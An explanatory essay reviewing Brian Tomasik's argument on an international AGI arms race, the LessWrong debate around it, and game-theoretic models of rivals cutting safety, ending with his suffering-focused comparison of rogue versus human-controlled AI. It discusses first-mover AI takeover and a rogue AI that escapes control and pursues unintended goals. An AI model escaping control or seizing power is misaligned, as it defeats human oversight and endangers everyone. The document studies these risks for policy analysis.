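# Brian Tomasik's "International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race"

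## What the essay argues

*International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* is a short essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and the far future with the aim of reducing suffering. It is about a possible AI arms race, in which states compete to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most mental tasks. Tomasik argues that hostility between states would make the arrival of AGI more dangerous, so promoting international cooperation could be valuable, though he worries that too much talk of a race might start one. He wrote the first version on 5 December 2013 and last revised it on 29 February 2016.

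Tomasik worked on search ranking for Microsoft's Bing from 2009 to 2013, according to his biographical page, *Brian Tomasik*. In 2013 he helped start the Foundational Research Institute, a think tank on how to reduce suffering in the long-run future. The *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* on the site Timelines dates the founding to July and his departure from Microsoft to October, so he wrote the essay in his first months of full-time research. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, calling its old name "confusing and grandiose" and describing its focus as risks of astronomical suffering (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020).

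Despite that history, the essay uses the word "suffering" only once. Tomasik says that a rush to build a "quick, hacky AI" would hurt human nations but perhaps benefit the unsafe AIs, and that people who care about those AIs should count this as a smaller loss. He adds that everyone could still gain, and suffering could fall, if the work went more slowly. He makes his suffering-focused case for cooperation in other essays.

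The essay exists in two versions with the same core argument. Tomasik posted the first in 2013 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, where it drew a long comment thread. The Center on Long-Term Risk hosts the second, from 2016. The later version cites two sources that came out after the first was posted, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and a blog post by Sam Altman (2015). It also includes at least one change that came out of the comments.

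### Why states would end up in control

AGI would threaten national security, Tomasik reasons, and a military would have to be very naive to let private research on it continue indefinitely. He expects that at some point the US military would confiscate the project from its owners, unless it were already ahead of them in secret. (The owners are Google or Goldman Sachs in the 2013 version, Google or Facebook in 2016.) He allows for three exceptions:

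- The AI's abilities shoot up so abruptly, in what LessWrong readers call a "foom", that nobody realizes what is coming.
- The private developers stay underground for long enough to finish. Better government surveillance makes this less likely.
- The developers move to a "safe haven" country where no one can take over their work. Tomasik suspects that other states might prevent this, much as they try to suppress terrorism abroad.

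Tomasik grants that any of these could happen, but he still finds it reasonably likely that governments would control AI development, or "at least partner closely with Google". Including partnership makes the forecast much looser, and Tomasik does not separate it from control. A state that has seized a laboratory can decide for itself how much testing is enough, but one that has only signed a contract with a laboratory may have to bargain over it.

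One LessWrong commenter proposed a fourth exception, that governments might overlook AGI until it was too late, and thought this might be worth encouraging. Tomasik leaned against this because two governments can negotiate treaties and deal with each other repeatedly, whereas a "Wild West" of unregulated private developers would find it much harder to coordinate.

Another commenter doubted that governments could write innovative software, having heard that they were struggling with basic websites. Others in the LessWrong thread cited the military research agency DARPA, whose forerunner created the network that became the internet, and the NSA's lead in cryptography. The sceptics had a point about talent, since many top engineers would rather earn $150,000 at Google than $200,000 working for the government. A paragraph in the 2016 text reads like a reply to these comments. Tomasik concedes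 that the US government as a whole is slow and fairly incompetent with computers, but points to the NSA, DARPA, the Manhattan Project and the Space Race.

Tomasik gives a better answer in the comment thread. AGI is unlike ordinary software because it is a security threat, he wrote, and governments could prohibit private development of it as they prohibit private sales of advanced weapons. If that is right, a state doesn't have to write better software than Google, as long as it has the power to stop Google and enough competence to continue the work. It would also have to notice the threat, and Tomasik agreed with a commenter that it might not.

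Tomasik takes Sam Altman to agree that governments will probably dominate in the long run, but Altman's post gives this forecast less support than it seems to. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman, then president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote that once governments get serious about superhuman machine intelligence "they are likely to out-resource any private company". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates the post to the first week of March that year. The line is an aside in a proposal to regulate companies, and Altman does not predict when, or whether, governments will get serious. He also expects US companies to be involved in some way and credits them with a "huge head start".

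### What the winner would gain

Tomasik argues that government development of AI could go wrong in at least two ways. Officials might botch the process because they do not see the risks, or they might use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes. He thinks international conflict would make both problems worse, since more hostile countries are more inclined to use AI as a weapon. He writes that whoever builds the first AI "can take over the world", which makes this "the ultimate arms race", and he gives a race between the United States and China as an example.

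Tomasik gives no argument for the takeover claim in the essay, and a LessWrong commenter asked for one. The commenter wrote that the first operating system, search engine and government did not take over the world, and that pioneers usually lose to bigger competitors that come after them. Tomasik replied that he had meant AGI throughout and had written "AI" for convenience. He cited as a precedent the first hominid species to develop human-level intelligence, which did take over.

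He then refined his claim, arguing that if research goes secret, a second team is unlikely to reach superhuman AI before the team that first reached human level. If research stays fully public, many teams might remain in close competition after one reaches human level, although he thought the leader could probably keep its lead by running its AGI at very high speed. The critic replied that economic pressure would soon push machine intelligence into products, and that faster progress speeds up everyone about equally.

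The two sides in the thread mostly traded analogies and didn't settle the matter. But in his reply, Tomasik makes the first mover's advantage depend on secrecy, a condition the essay omits when it asserts that advantage. The condition affects the rest of the argument because if the team that finishes second still has a say in the outcome, losing the race is less bad, and teams have less reason to cut corners to win.

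### Why racing makes AGI more dangerous

A team that skimps on safety measures improves its odds of finishing first. Tomasik relies here on a mathematical model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two months before his essay. The situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Two states that each cut safety work to get ahead of the other could likewise both end up worse off than if neither had.

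Tomasik notes that outsiders sometimes benefit from prisoner's dilemmas. The police benefit when the prisoners inform, and consumers benefit when companies undercut one another. Arms races also speed up innovation, which is good if the product is beneficial and carries little risk, but he does not think this is true of AGI.

One commenter expected no cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik replied that many real cases are iterated, meaning that the same players meet again and can respond to each other's previous moves. His example is a country that pushes ahead faster than it had agreed to. An international body could also offer side payments to discourage defection.

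A commenter addressed as Eli saw no dilemma, arguing that an AI nobody can control kills everyone no matter who built it, so every state has a good reason not to build one. Tomasik answered that a state which would rather win than let a rival win may accept some extra risk of killing everyone in return for a better chance of winning.

The 2016 text also draws on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to argue that competing teams could not share what they learn about controlling AI, which would reduce safety. Tomasik immediately qualifies this, because the teams would not share insights about capability either. The same secrecy would therefore slow everyone down, and the net effect was unclear to him. His point is fair but awkward for his thesis, because it means that some kinds of rivalry might delay AI.

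### Whose values the AI would serve

Tomasik also thinks a race would narrow the range of people whose values count. He makes this point using coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that the AI should work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and should act where those wishes agree. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B.

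Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to draw on all of humankind, partly to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the AI's starting point. He asked what advice he would give al-Qaeda programmers if they were building such an AI and sincerely wanted to get it right, and resolved to follow that advice himself. Hostile states are unlikely to show such restraint. Tomasik imagines that in a new Cold War, people would react with disbelief to anyone who proposed including "the evil Chinese" in an American CEV.

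A commenter named Isaac_Davis objected that a true CEV might not depend much on the country it started from. Tomasik agreed and edited the post to say that a pure CEV that began with Americans alone would presumably come to count Chinese values as well, because people would become more enlightened along the way. The passage remains in the 2016 text.

Yudkowsky gives that "presumably" some support. In his scheme, the first extrapolation may rewrite the rules for the next one, and he suggests that it could even extend citizenship to chimpanzees. An American extrapolation could surely admit the Chinese. But he measures agreement by how many people want something and how strongly, so the starting population matters. He also left open whether different satisfactory definitions of the procedure would lead to the same result. Convergence seems possible, but nobody in the exchange showed that it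 would happen.

Tomasik's argument does not depend on this point, because he thought an imperfect substitute for CEV was much more likely than CEV itself. If something like an ordinary democratic vote determined the AI's values, no process of idealized reflection would push American voters to consider anyone else, and leaving the Chinese out could produce a more parochial result. Excluding them would also give China more reason to fear an American AI, which would increase the hostility that led to the exclusion.

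Another commenter was happy to exclude people, arguing that a correct CEV of Americans alone would beat a botched CEV of everyone, and that one drawn from the commenter's own friends and a few trusted authorities would be better still. Tomasik replied that everyone else would prefer their own friends too, and that the reason to include more people is compromise. The commenter countered that a small, secret team has no need to compromise. That is true of one team considered alone, but its rivals can reason the same way.

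### Remedies and advice to donors

Tomasik calls the prevention of an AI arms race an important topic for research, one that could learn from efforts to control nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Apart from stronger arms control, he lists seven things that might help:

1. Better international institutions, such as an improved United Nations, that can enforce agreements when one state defects.
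2. In the long run, some form of global governance, which might restrain conflict between states as national governments reduce violence within them.
3. Better drafting and enforcement of nonproliferation treaties.
4. Better scholarship, in game theory and international relations, on what causes arms races and how to avert them.
5. Better verification, meaning ways to check that the parties to an agreement are keeping it.
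6. Moral tolerance and a multicultural outlook, to weaken nationalism.
7. More trade, democracy and other forces that have historically made war less likely.

Tomasik gives each item a line or two and does not rank them or estimate their costs. The sixth, reducing nationalism, is the most fundamental. He observes that there would be no point in racing if neither Americans nor Chinese cared which government won. In the comments he added that a more internationalist outlook could change the payoffs enough that the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Treaties and inspections, by contrast, are meant to contain the temptation to defect and do not remove it. But nationalism is also about the hardest item on the list to change, and Tomasik proposes no method. In the 2016 text he says that the best hope may be global unification, since a single world government would have nobody to race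 against, but he warns against relying on it.

Tomasik was writing for effective altruists, people who try to direct their money and effort to wherever these will do the most good. He reminds them that world peace is a popular goal, so they should not expect to find cheap opportunities that everyone else has missed, although nuclear nonproliferation seemed to him underfunded even compared with anti-poverty charities. He suspected (his word) that more direct technical research on AI safety had higher expected value, and named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky founded, as the model for it. He suggested cooperation, a more mainstream cause, to donors who did not want to fund MIRI. He also wondered whether GiveWell, which evaluates charities, might study cooperation as a separate subject. He gives no figures for any of these comparisons.

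## Game-theoretic models of why rivals cut safety

Tomasik took most of his game theory from earlier writers, especially the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues. That model supports his main claim, that hostility makes a race more dangerous. It supports his preference for a race between governments less strongly. Several later authors doubt that the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

### Earlier work on AI races

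Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 model, had already discussed the subject in *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009), which Tomasik cites on government surveillance. In an April 2011 abstract for a book on the technological singularity, Shulman and Armstrong compared an AI race with the nuclear one. They expected agreements to control AI to benefit states more than nuclear agreements, because AI development alone could cause a catastrophe. They also expected AI agreements to be harder to reach, because inspectors would have no rare materials or large plants to look for.

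The abstract also gives an argument for a claim Tomasik left unsupported, that the first AI could take over the world. The first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs years apart, in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. If AI greatly accelerated research, a rival only months behind could be many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely. This argument assumes a large speed-up that stays within one country, and Shulman and Armstrong left the question of whether this is feasible to the full paper. They also promised a simple model in which the risk of catastrophe would depend on the number of competitors, luck, the trade-off between risk and speed, and how much each competitor wanted to be first.

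In a 2010 paper that Tomasik quotes, the philosopher David Chalmers reported asking cadets and staff at West Point whether the US military might try to prevent advanced AI because of its dangers. They thought not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. The economist James Miller posted an extract from his book *Singularity Rising* (2012) under Tomasik's essay. He thought nations might race at full speed even if they knew that haste could destroy the world, and that the prisoner's dilemma might keep them from reaching an agreement.

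Tomasik's contribution was mostly to apply the theory. He asked what the race meant for donors and for whose values an AI would serve, and he argued for preferring two governments to many companies. The later modelling literature builds on the 2013 paper. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) call that paper foundational in their review of prior work and do not cite Tomasik. Citations can't show whether he influenced donors, his intended readers.

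### A worked example

In the LessWrong thread, a commenter named Eli thought that no state had reason to build an AI that would kill everyone. Tomasik illustrated his reply with a numerical example in which a state values winning at 4, a rival's win at 2, and everyone dying at 0.

Tomasik gave no probabilities, so the odds here are only illustrative. If two states have even chances of winning and both take full precautions, each expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. If one state skimps on safety, it can raise its chance of winning to 70%, but its AI will kill everyone with probability d if it wins. That state then expects 0.7 × (1 − d) × 4 + 0.3 × 2, which is more than 3 as long as d is below about 14%. At that limit, it accepts a 10% overall chance of killing everyone to raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points. If the rival's win were also worth 4 to it, rather than 2, no added risk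 would be worth taking.

The rival can make the same calculation. With d at 10%, a state that skimps alone expects 3.12, and its careful rival expects 2.46. If both skimp, the odds return to even and each expects 2.7. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by skimping whatever the other does, but when both skimp, each expects less than the 3 it would get if both stayed careful.

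### The 2013 model

Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose how much safety to give up. Each of n teams draws a capability c at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity. At 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Tomasik's payoffs, divided by four, are 1, 0.5 and 0, which corresponds to e = 0.5.

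The maximum capability μ sets how much skill counts compared with corner-cutting. At μ = 0.5, a team that drops all its precautions gains an advantage twice the largest possible difference in skill. When μ is close to 0, teams take no precautions in the only equilibrium.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The authors thought this close to the real state of AI research at the time, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

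- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes more likely to fail in the cases where it would have won anyway. This costs ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). This is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If μ is at least en, every team takes full precautions.

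With two teams and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 75% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.5 and zero at e = 0.25. This is the best formal support for Tomasik's essay. Halving the enmity in his example removes the danger without a treaty or inspections, and his remark that nobody would race if nobody cared which government won corresponds to e = 0. Armstrong and colleagues drew much the same lesson and recommended trust-building, joint projects and common aims. But nobody has measured enmity between states on this scale, and the value of μ is arbitrary, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the percentages.

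The model also assumes that safety always slows development. The policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned this in comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book. He wrote that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. He thought the model as it stood was probably too simple to fit reality. Ten years later he was more worried about the race itself, warning in an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that rapid development is driving developers to cut corners.

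### Two states or many developers

Tomasik based his preference for two governments over a "Wild West" of private developers (a dozen in his 2016 text) on treaties and repeated dealings. The 2013 model includes neither, but it supports his preference because adding teams can raise the risk of disaster. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises that risk from 50% to 80%.

That comparison holds enmity fixed, but there is no reason to expect companies and hostile states to have the same amount of it. When nobody knows anyone's capability, enmity (e) and the number of developers (n) affect the risk only through their product. Five developers with enmity of 0.2, or a dozen with enmity of about 0.08, are therefore as dangerous as two states with enmity of 0.5. Google might mind losing to Microsoft much less than the United States would mind losing to China. The more seriously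 one takes Tomasik's fear of a new Cold War, the weaker this argument for leaving the race to governments becomes. His point about treaties remains, but it depends on governments being willing to sign them.

Fewer teams are generally safer, but there can be an exception when each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. In that case, only weak teams take large risks. Adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins, and when skill matters enough, this outweighs the extra competition. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the formulas give a risk of 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. At μ = 2, they give 19% and 44%. In this comparison, adding teams helps only where the risk is already small, which is a weak reason to split teams up.

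### What rivals know about each other

The most surprising result in the 2013 paper concerns information. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the second team, and equals Δ/e up to the same maximum. A leader with a close rival cuts its precautions, while a leader far ahead can afford them. For two teams with Tomasik's enmity of 0.5, the risk of disaster works out as follows:

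| What each team knows | μ = 0.5 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 78% | 19% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 23% |

The race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, whether skill or corner-cutting matters more. This counts against the hope that openness will calm a race, and Armstrong and colleagues call it an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. If teams already know their own capabilities, publishing them reduces the danger when corner-cutting matters more than skill, but increases it slightly when skill matters more.

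In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalize that model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by adding luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The paper finds that public information is riskier than secrecy when the race is highly decisive, but that secrecy is riskier otherwise.

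Both effects have historical examples. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the United States, believing it was behind, rushed to build its own. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Openness had the opposite effect with Sputnik, whose public launch led Eisenhower to prioritize a satellite program he had allowed to drift. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't count as a test of it.

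Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, objects to ignorance for a different reason. She argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, in which states may miscalculate, so faster development could be stabilizing. The 2013 model leaves out such miscalculation between states.

None of this counts directly against verification, one of Tomasik's remedies. Verification checks whether a rival has kept a promise rather than how capable it is, and the 2013 model doesn't include promises. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. But in practice, an inspector who checks a promise will probably learn something about capability too. One of Miller's fictional presidents rejects mutual monitoring for another reason, arguing that each side would build a fake program for the other to watch.

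Tomasik's disagreement with Bostrom is about a different kind of information: research results. Tomasik pointed out that secrecy would slow work on capability as well as on safety. But the summary in *Superintelligence 28* lists slower progress among the benefits Bostrom expected from collaboration, because teams that aren't racing have less need to hurry. Since secrecy slows a race and the pressure to win speeds it up, Tomasik was right to call the net effect unclear.

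Sharing capability also narrows the gap between rivals, and in the 2013 model a leader cuts safety when a rival is close behind. Sharing might be safer as part of a bargain. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), model a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard, which in return gives up the dangerous technology. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. One advantage over the side payments Tomasik suggested is that the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, whereas a promise of money may not be credible without someone to enforce it.

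### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Tomasik's payoffs stop producing a prisoner's dilemma once cutting safety is dangerous enough. If the risk of disaster after a careless win rises from 10% to 20% and the illustrative odds otherwise stay the same, a state that skimps on safety while its rival is careful expects a payoff of 2.84, less than the 3 it would get if both were careful. But if its rival skimps, it expects 2.40 by skimping too and only 2.32 by staying careful.

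This is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is. Mutual care and mutual skimping on safety are both Nash equilibria. With these numbers, a state should stay careful if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. When the risk is above 25%, being careful is the better choice whatever the rival does, and Eli's objection to Tomasik is correct.

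Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They accept the assumptions of advocates of racing that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a rival that believed this might attack before the project was finished. Winning is also much less attractive than it looks, because a system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and even a controlled one could give a few people at home enough power to end democracy.

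Their example gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. On the reading that fits their text, a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will, so it needs very little trust. In another, less comforting example, a state expects a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that a rival will build one if it does not. If it regards both outcomes as equally bad, it will build.

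The conclusion depends heavily on what holding back means. In the 2013 model, somebody always builds the AI, and the teams choose only how carefully to build it. Katzke and Futerman let both states decline to build it, which adds an outcome where neither has to fear losing. That outcome is a large part of why cooperation looks so good in their table, and whether it is realistic depends on whether each state can verify that the other isn't building the AI.

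Abraham and colleagues give a formula for when a race between two countries is a prisoner's dilemma. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. The slower country still comes first with probability x, and if either country accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. If it is less than c, mutual restraint is also stable. With Tomasik's values of A = 4 and B = 2, and with x = 0.3, the boundary is at c = 0.4.

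In a repeated version of the game, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, which tests Tomasik's hope that repeated play would help. Countries can then punish a defector by accelerating permanently. This threat deters defection best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and countries benefit reasonably well from restraint in the meantime. It is weaker when AGI seems close, because little time remains to punish a defector.

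In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against racing by revising the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. At first, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival 0. They then argue that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes and may not bring domination, so they lower the payoffs to 1 for mutual racing and 3 for racing alone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

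That is true only in the strict sense. In the revised table, a state does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well either way if its rival holds back, so any doubt about the rival would still lead it to race. Their stronger argument is that the two states' choices are not independent. A state that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, so believing that a race is inevitable may help cause one. They add that a state can use agreements, or carefully limited deterrence, to make its rival less likely to race.

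Three papers from 2026 also model AI races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. That risk is slightly above the level at which a side in Tomasik's example stops gaining from being the only one to skimp on safety. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms facing a high enough risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, they fall into a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the other will quit first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes one obstacle to monitoring, a delay before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities.

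### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a race of this kind in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

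The results supported neither of the two main preregistered predictions. Players chose the unsafe option about as often under a 90% maximum as under a 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Being ahead tended to make them more careful, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

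People who respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves are behaving roughly as one would expect in a trust dilemma, which gives some support to Tomasik's emphasis on how rivals see each other. But in the experiment, the setback hit only the player who had taken the risk. The experiment does not test how people behave when a careless winner also kills the loser, as in Tomasik's race.

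## Whether cooperation would reduce suffering

In the models of AI races, a disaster is the worst outcome because it kills everyone. Someone whose main concern is suffering may rank the outcomes differently. An AI that killed everyone would end human suffering, but it might then create far more elsewhere, and so might an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted. In companion essays that he began between 2011 and 2014, Tomasik explains why he thinks cooperation would reduce suffering.

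### Astronomical suffering

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several. On some, happiness can outweigh suffering, but only if there is much more of it. Negative utilitarians go further and would always choose an act that adds no intense suffering over one that does. A more moderate view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

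An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything on Earth so far. The guide's nearest precedent is factory farming, an unintended result of industrial progress. The meat industry now kills about 70 billion land animals a year. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) describes how a civilization that spread through space might cause even more suffering. It might carry wild animals to other planets, or simulate evolution in enough detail that the simulated animals felt pain. It might also run "suffering subroutines", parts of larger programs that learn through something like pain. Most of these scenarios assume that software can suffer, which the guide acknowledges is philosophically controversial.

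### Gains from compromise

Tomasik's main argument for cooperation is that rivals can often get more of what they want from a deal than from a fight. His example in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) is a race to build AGI between deep ecologists, who want to preserve nature as it is, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so with even odds, each expects 50 from fighting.

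They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik values this deal at about 60 for each side. The ecologists keep 40% of the animals but 60% of the value, because they keep the species that matter most to them.

Sharing control works because the first share meets each side's most important wishes, and later shares add less. Rivals can also gain by trading different resources. For example, one might want stars for energy while the other wants planets for metal.

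Compromise can fail for several reasons, and Tomasik discusses most of them:

- **Increasing returns.** Someone who values a happy brain by the square of its size would rather gamble. An even chance of all the matter in reach, M, is worth M²/2, but a guaranteed half is worth only M²/4.
- **Sacred values.** Offering people money to give up something they hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, though they may exchange it for another sacred value.
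- **Disagreement about the odds.** If both sides expect to win, no split may satisfy them, and each has a motive to exaggerate its strength.
- **Lack of enforcement.** A faction that has won control of everything has no opponent left to hold it to a promise.

The last problem is the most serious for an AI race. The parties would have to agree before anyone won, and then build the agreement into an AI that reliably kept its goals. Tomasik thought making an AI do this would be very hard. He also considered inspections between distant galaxies, where a single exchange of messages could take 110 million years. He concluded that the easiest time to divide the future is before anyone leaves Earth.

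Any deal would also depend on each side's power. Tomasik works through a case in which the welfarists have only a 20% chance of winning, and a standard bargaining formula gives them a payoff of about 34, compared with the 20 they would expect from fighting. That is encouraging for a minority, but only if it takes part in the bargaining. In a race between the United States and China, neither side would be devoted to reducing suffering. A bargain would give each government more of what it wanted, and if neither cared much about animals or digital minds, they might trade those concerns away.

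### The lower-bound calculation

A month after the arms-race essay, Tomasik tried to put a number on the benefits in *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014). He estimated how much future suffering one person could prevent by working on cooperation for a year, using figures that he considered conservatively low. Each of these probabilities assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

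- 40% that humanity avoids extinction from causes other than AI for the next few centuries
- 20% that it develops AGI in that time
- 5% that the AI takes on human values
- 5% that those values then last indefinitely
- 10% that nations would by default compete to build an AI serving their own values
- 10% that a very large effort could turn this competition into compromise

Together these give a chance of 1 in 500,000. The effort Tomasik has in mind would occupy 1% of workers, about 50 million people, for 200 years. That is 10 billion person-years, and he assumes each contributes equally.

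Tomasik then supposes that two evenly matched powers differ slightly in how much they care about suffering. If one wins, the future contains an amount X of suffering, and if the other wins, 1.02X, for an average of 1.01X. He supposes that a compromise would lower this average to 1.009X, a reduction of about 0.1%. He gives a 10% chance that the difference between the powers would persist in their AIs.

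The last factor accounts for efforts that backfire. Tomasik assumes that work intended to promote cooperation has a 65% chance of helping and a 35% chance of doing equal harm, so he multiplies by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. By this calculation, each person-year of work prevents 6 × 10⁻²¹ of all future suffering.

To estimate the total expected suffering, Tomasik starts with Bostrom's figure of 10⁴⁸ years of human-like experience in our supercluster of galaxies. He assumes that one part in 100,000 of it is suffering and gives such a future a probability of 10⁻⁸. He multiplies by a further 10⁻¹⁰ because it would be an extraordinary coincidence for people alive now to influence so many lives. That leaves 10²⁵ expected years of suffering. Multiplying this by the earlier result gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work, or about 150 days per dollar at a salary of $150,000.

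Tomasik cautioned against comparing these figures with ordinary estimates of charities' cost-effectiveness. He called his inputs "noisy and arbitrary", and changing the discount for coincidence from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵ raises the answer to 6 billion years. The calculation also follows only one narrow path into the future, while other kinds of work would have long-run effects too. He thought promoting compromise probably would not come out ahead in such a calculation. He saw a stronger argument in the fact that helping many value systems at once seemed "more robustly positive than almost anything else".

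A more basic problem is that the backfire factor determines whether the estimate is positive or negative. If p is the chance that the work helps, each person-year of work prevents an expected 200,000 × (2p − 1) years of suffering. At 55% this is 20,000, at 50% it is zero, and at 45% the work adds 20,000 years of suffering. Lowering the other probabilities changes only the size of the estimate, so it is a lower bound only for someone already confident that the work does more good than harm. As an example of how the work could backfire, Tomasik suggests that activists might change nuclear policy in a way that weakens deterrence.

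The calculation also leaves out the arms-race essay's main concern, the danger that racing teams cut back on safety and lose control of their AI. It measures only what two powers gain by reconciling their values in futures where an AI has already adopted human values and kept them. Including the danger would require another term, which could be positive or negative depending on whether losing control leads to more suffering or less.

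### Other benefits of peace

Tomasik lists seven further reasons for people who want to reduce suffering to support international cooperation. Slowing or avoiding a race would give humanity more time to improve its institutions and think about ethics before making irreversible decisions. Peace could also make it easier to protect digital minds, since laws or norms on their welfare would need a stable society to uphold them. And because nearly everyone wants peace, working for it could earn goodwill from people with other values, who might help in return.

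Tomasik thinks the strongest reason for cooperation is that most future suffering may come from something nobody can yet foresee, and a more cooperative world would leave later generations better placed to deal with it. This argument doesn't depend on the lower-bound figures, but it does assume that those generations will care about suffering. In the 2011 essay, he doubts a similar argument for keeping options open, because people who discovered vast new computing power would probably use it to create more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

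### Whether safer AI would mean less suffering

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, much of which he wrote in 2014, Tomasik leaves open whether a rogue AI, one that pursues unintended goals and escapes control, would be worse than an AI under human control. He scores each kind of future with numbers he admits are made up, using negative numbers for suffering caused. He gives no totals, so the last row shows the sums.

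| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Extreme projects humans would think crazy | −10 | |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | | −15 |
| Discoveries that allow more universes or computation | −100 | −70 |
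| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

Humans have more empathy, which improves their score for experiments, but they would also want to create many minds like their own, and some humans are cruel. The totals slightly favour the rogue AI, although Tomasik later writes that a first guess "may tip in favor of a human-inspired AI". No conclusion should depend on an 18-point gap between invented numbers. Raising the human score for unforeseen benefits from 50 to 70 would reverse the ranking. A rogue AI that wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, might also score far better than −210 because it would prefer a smaller universe.

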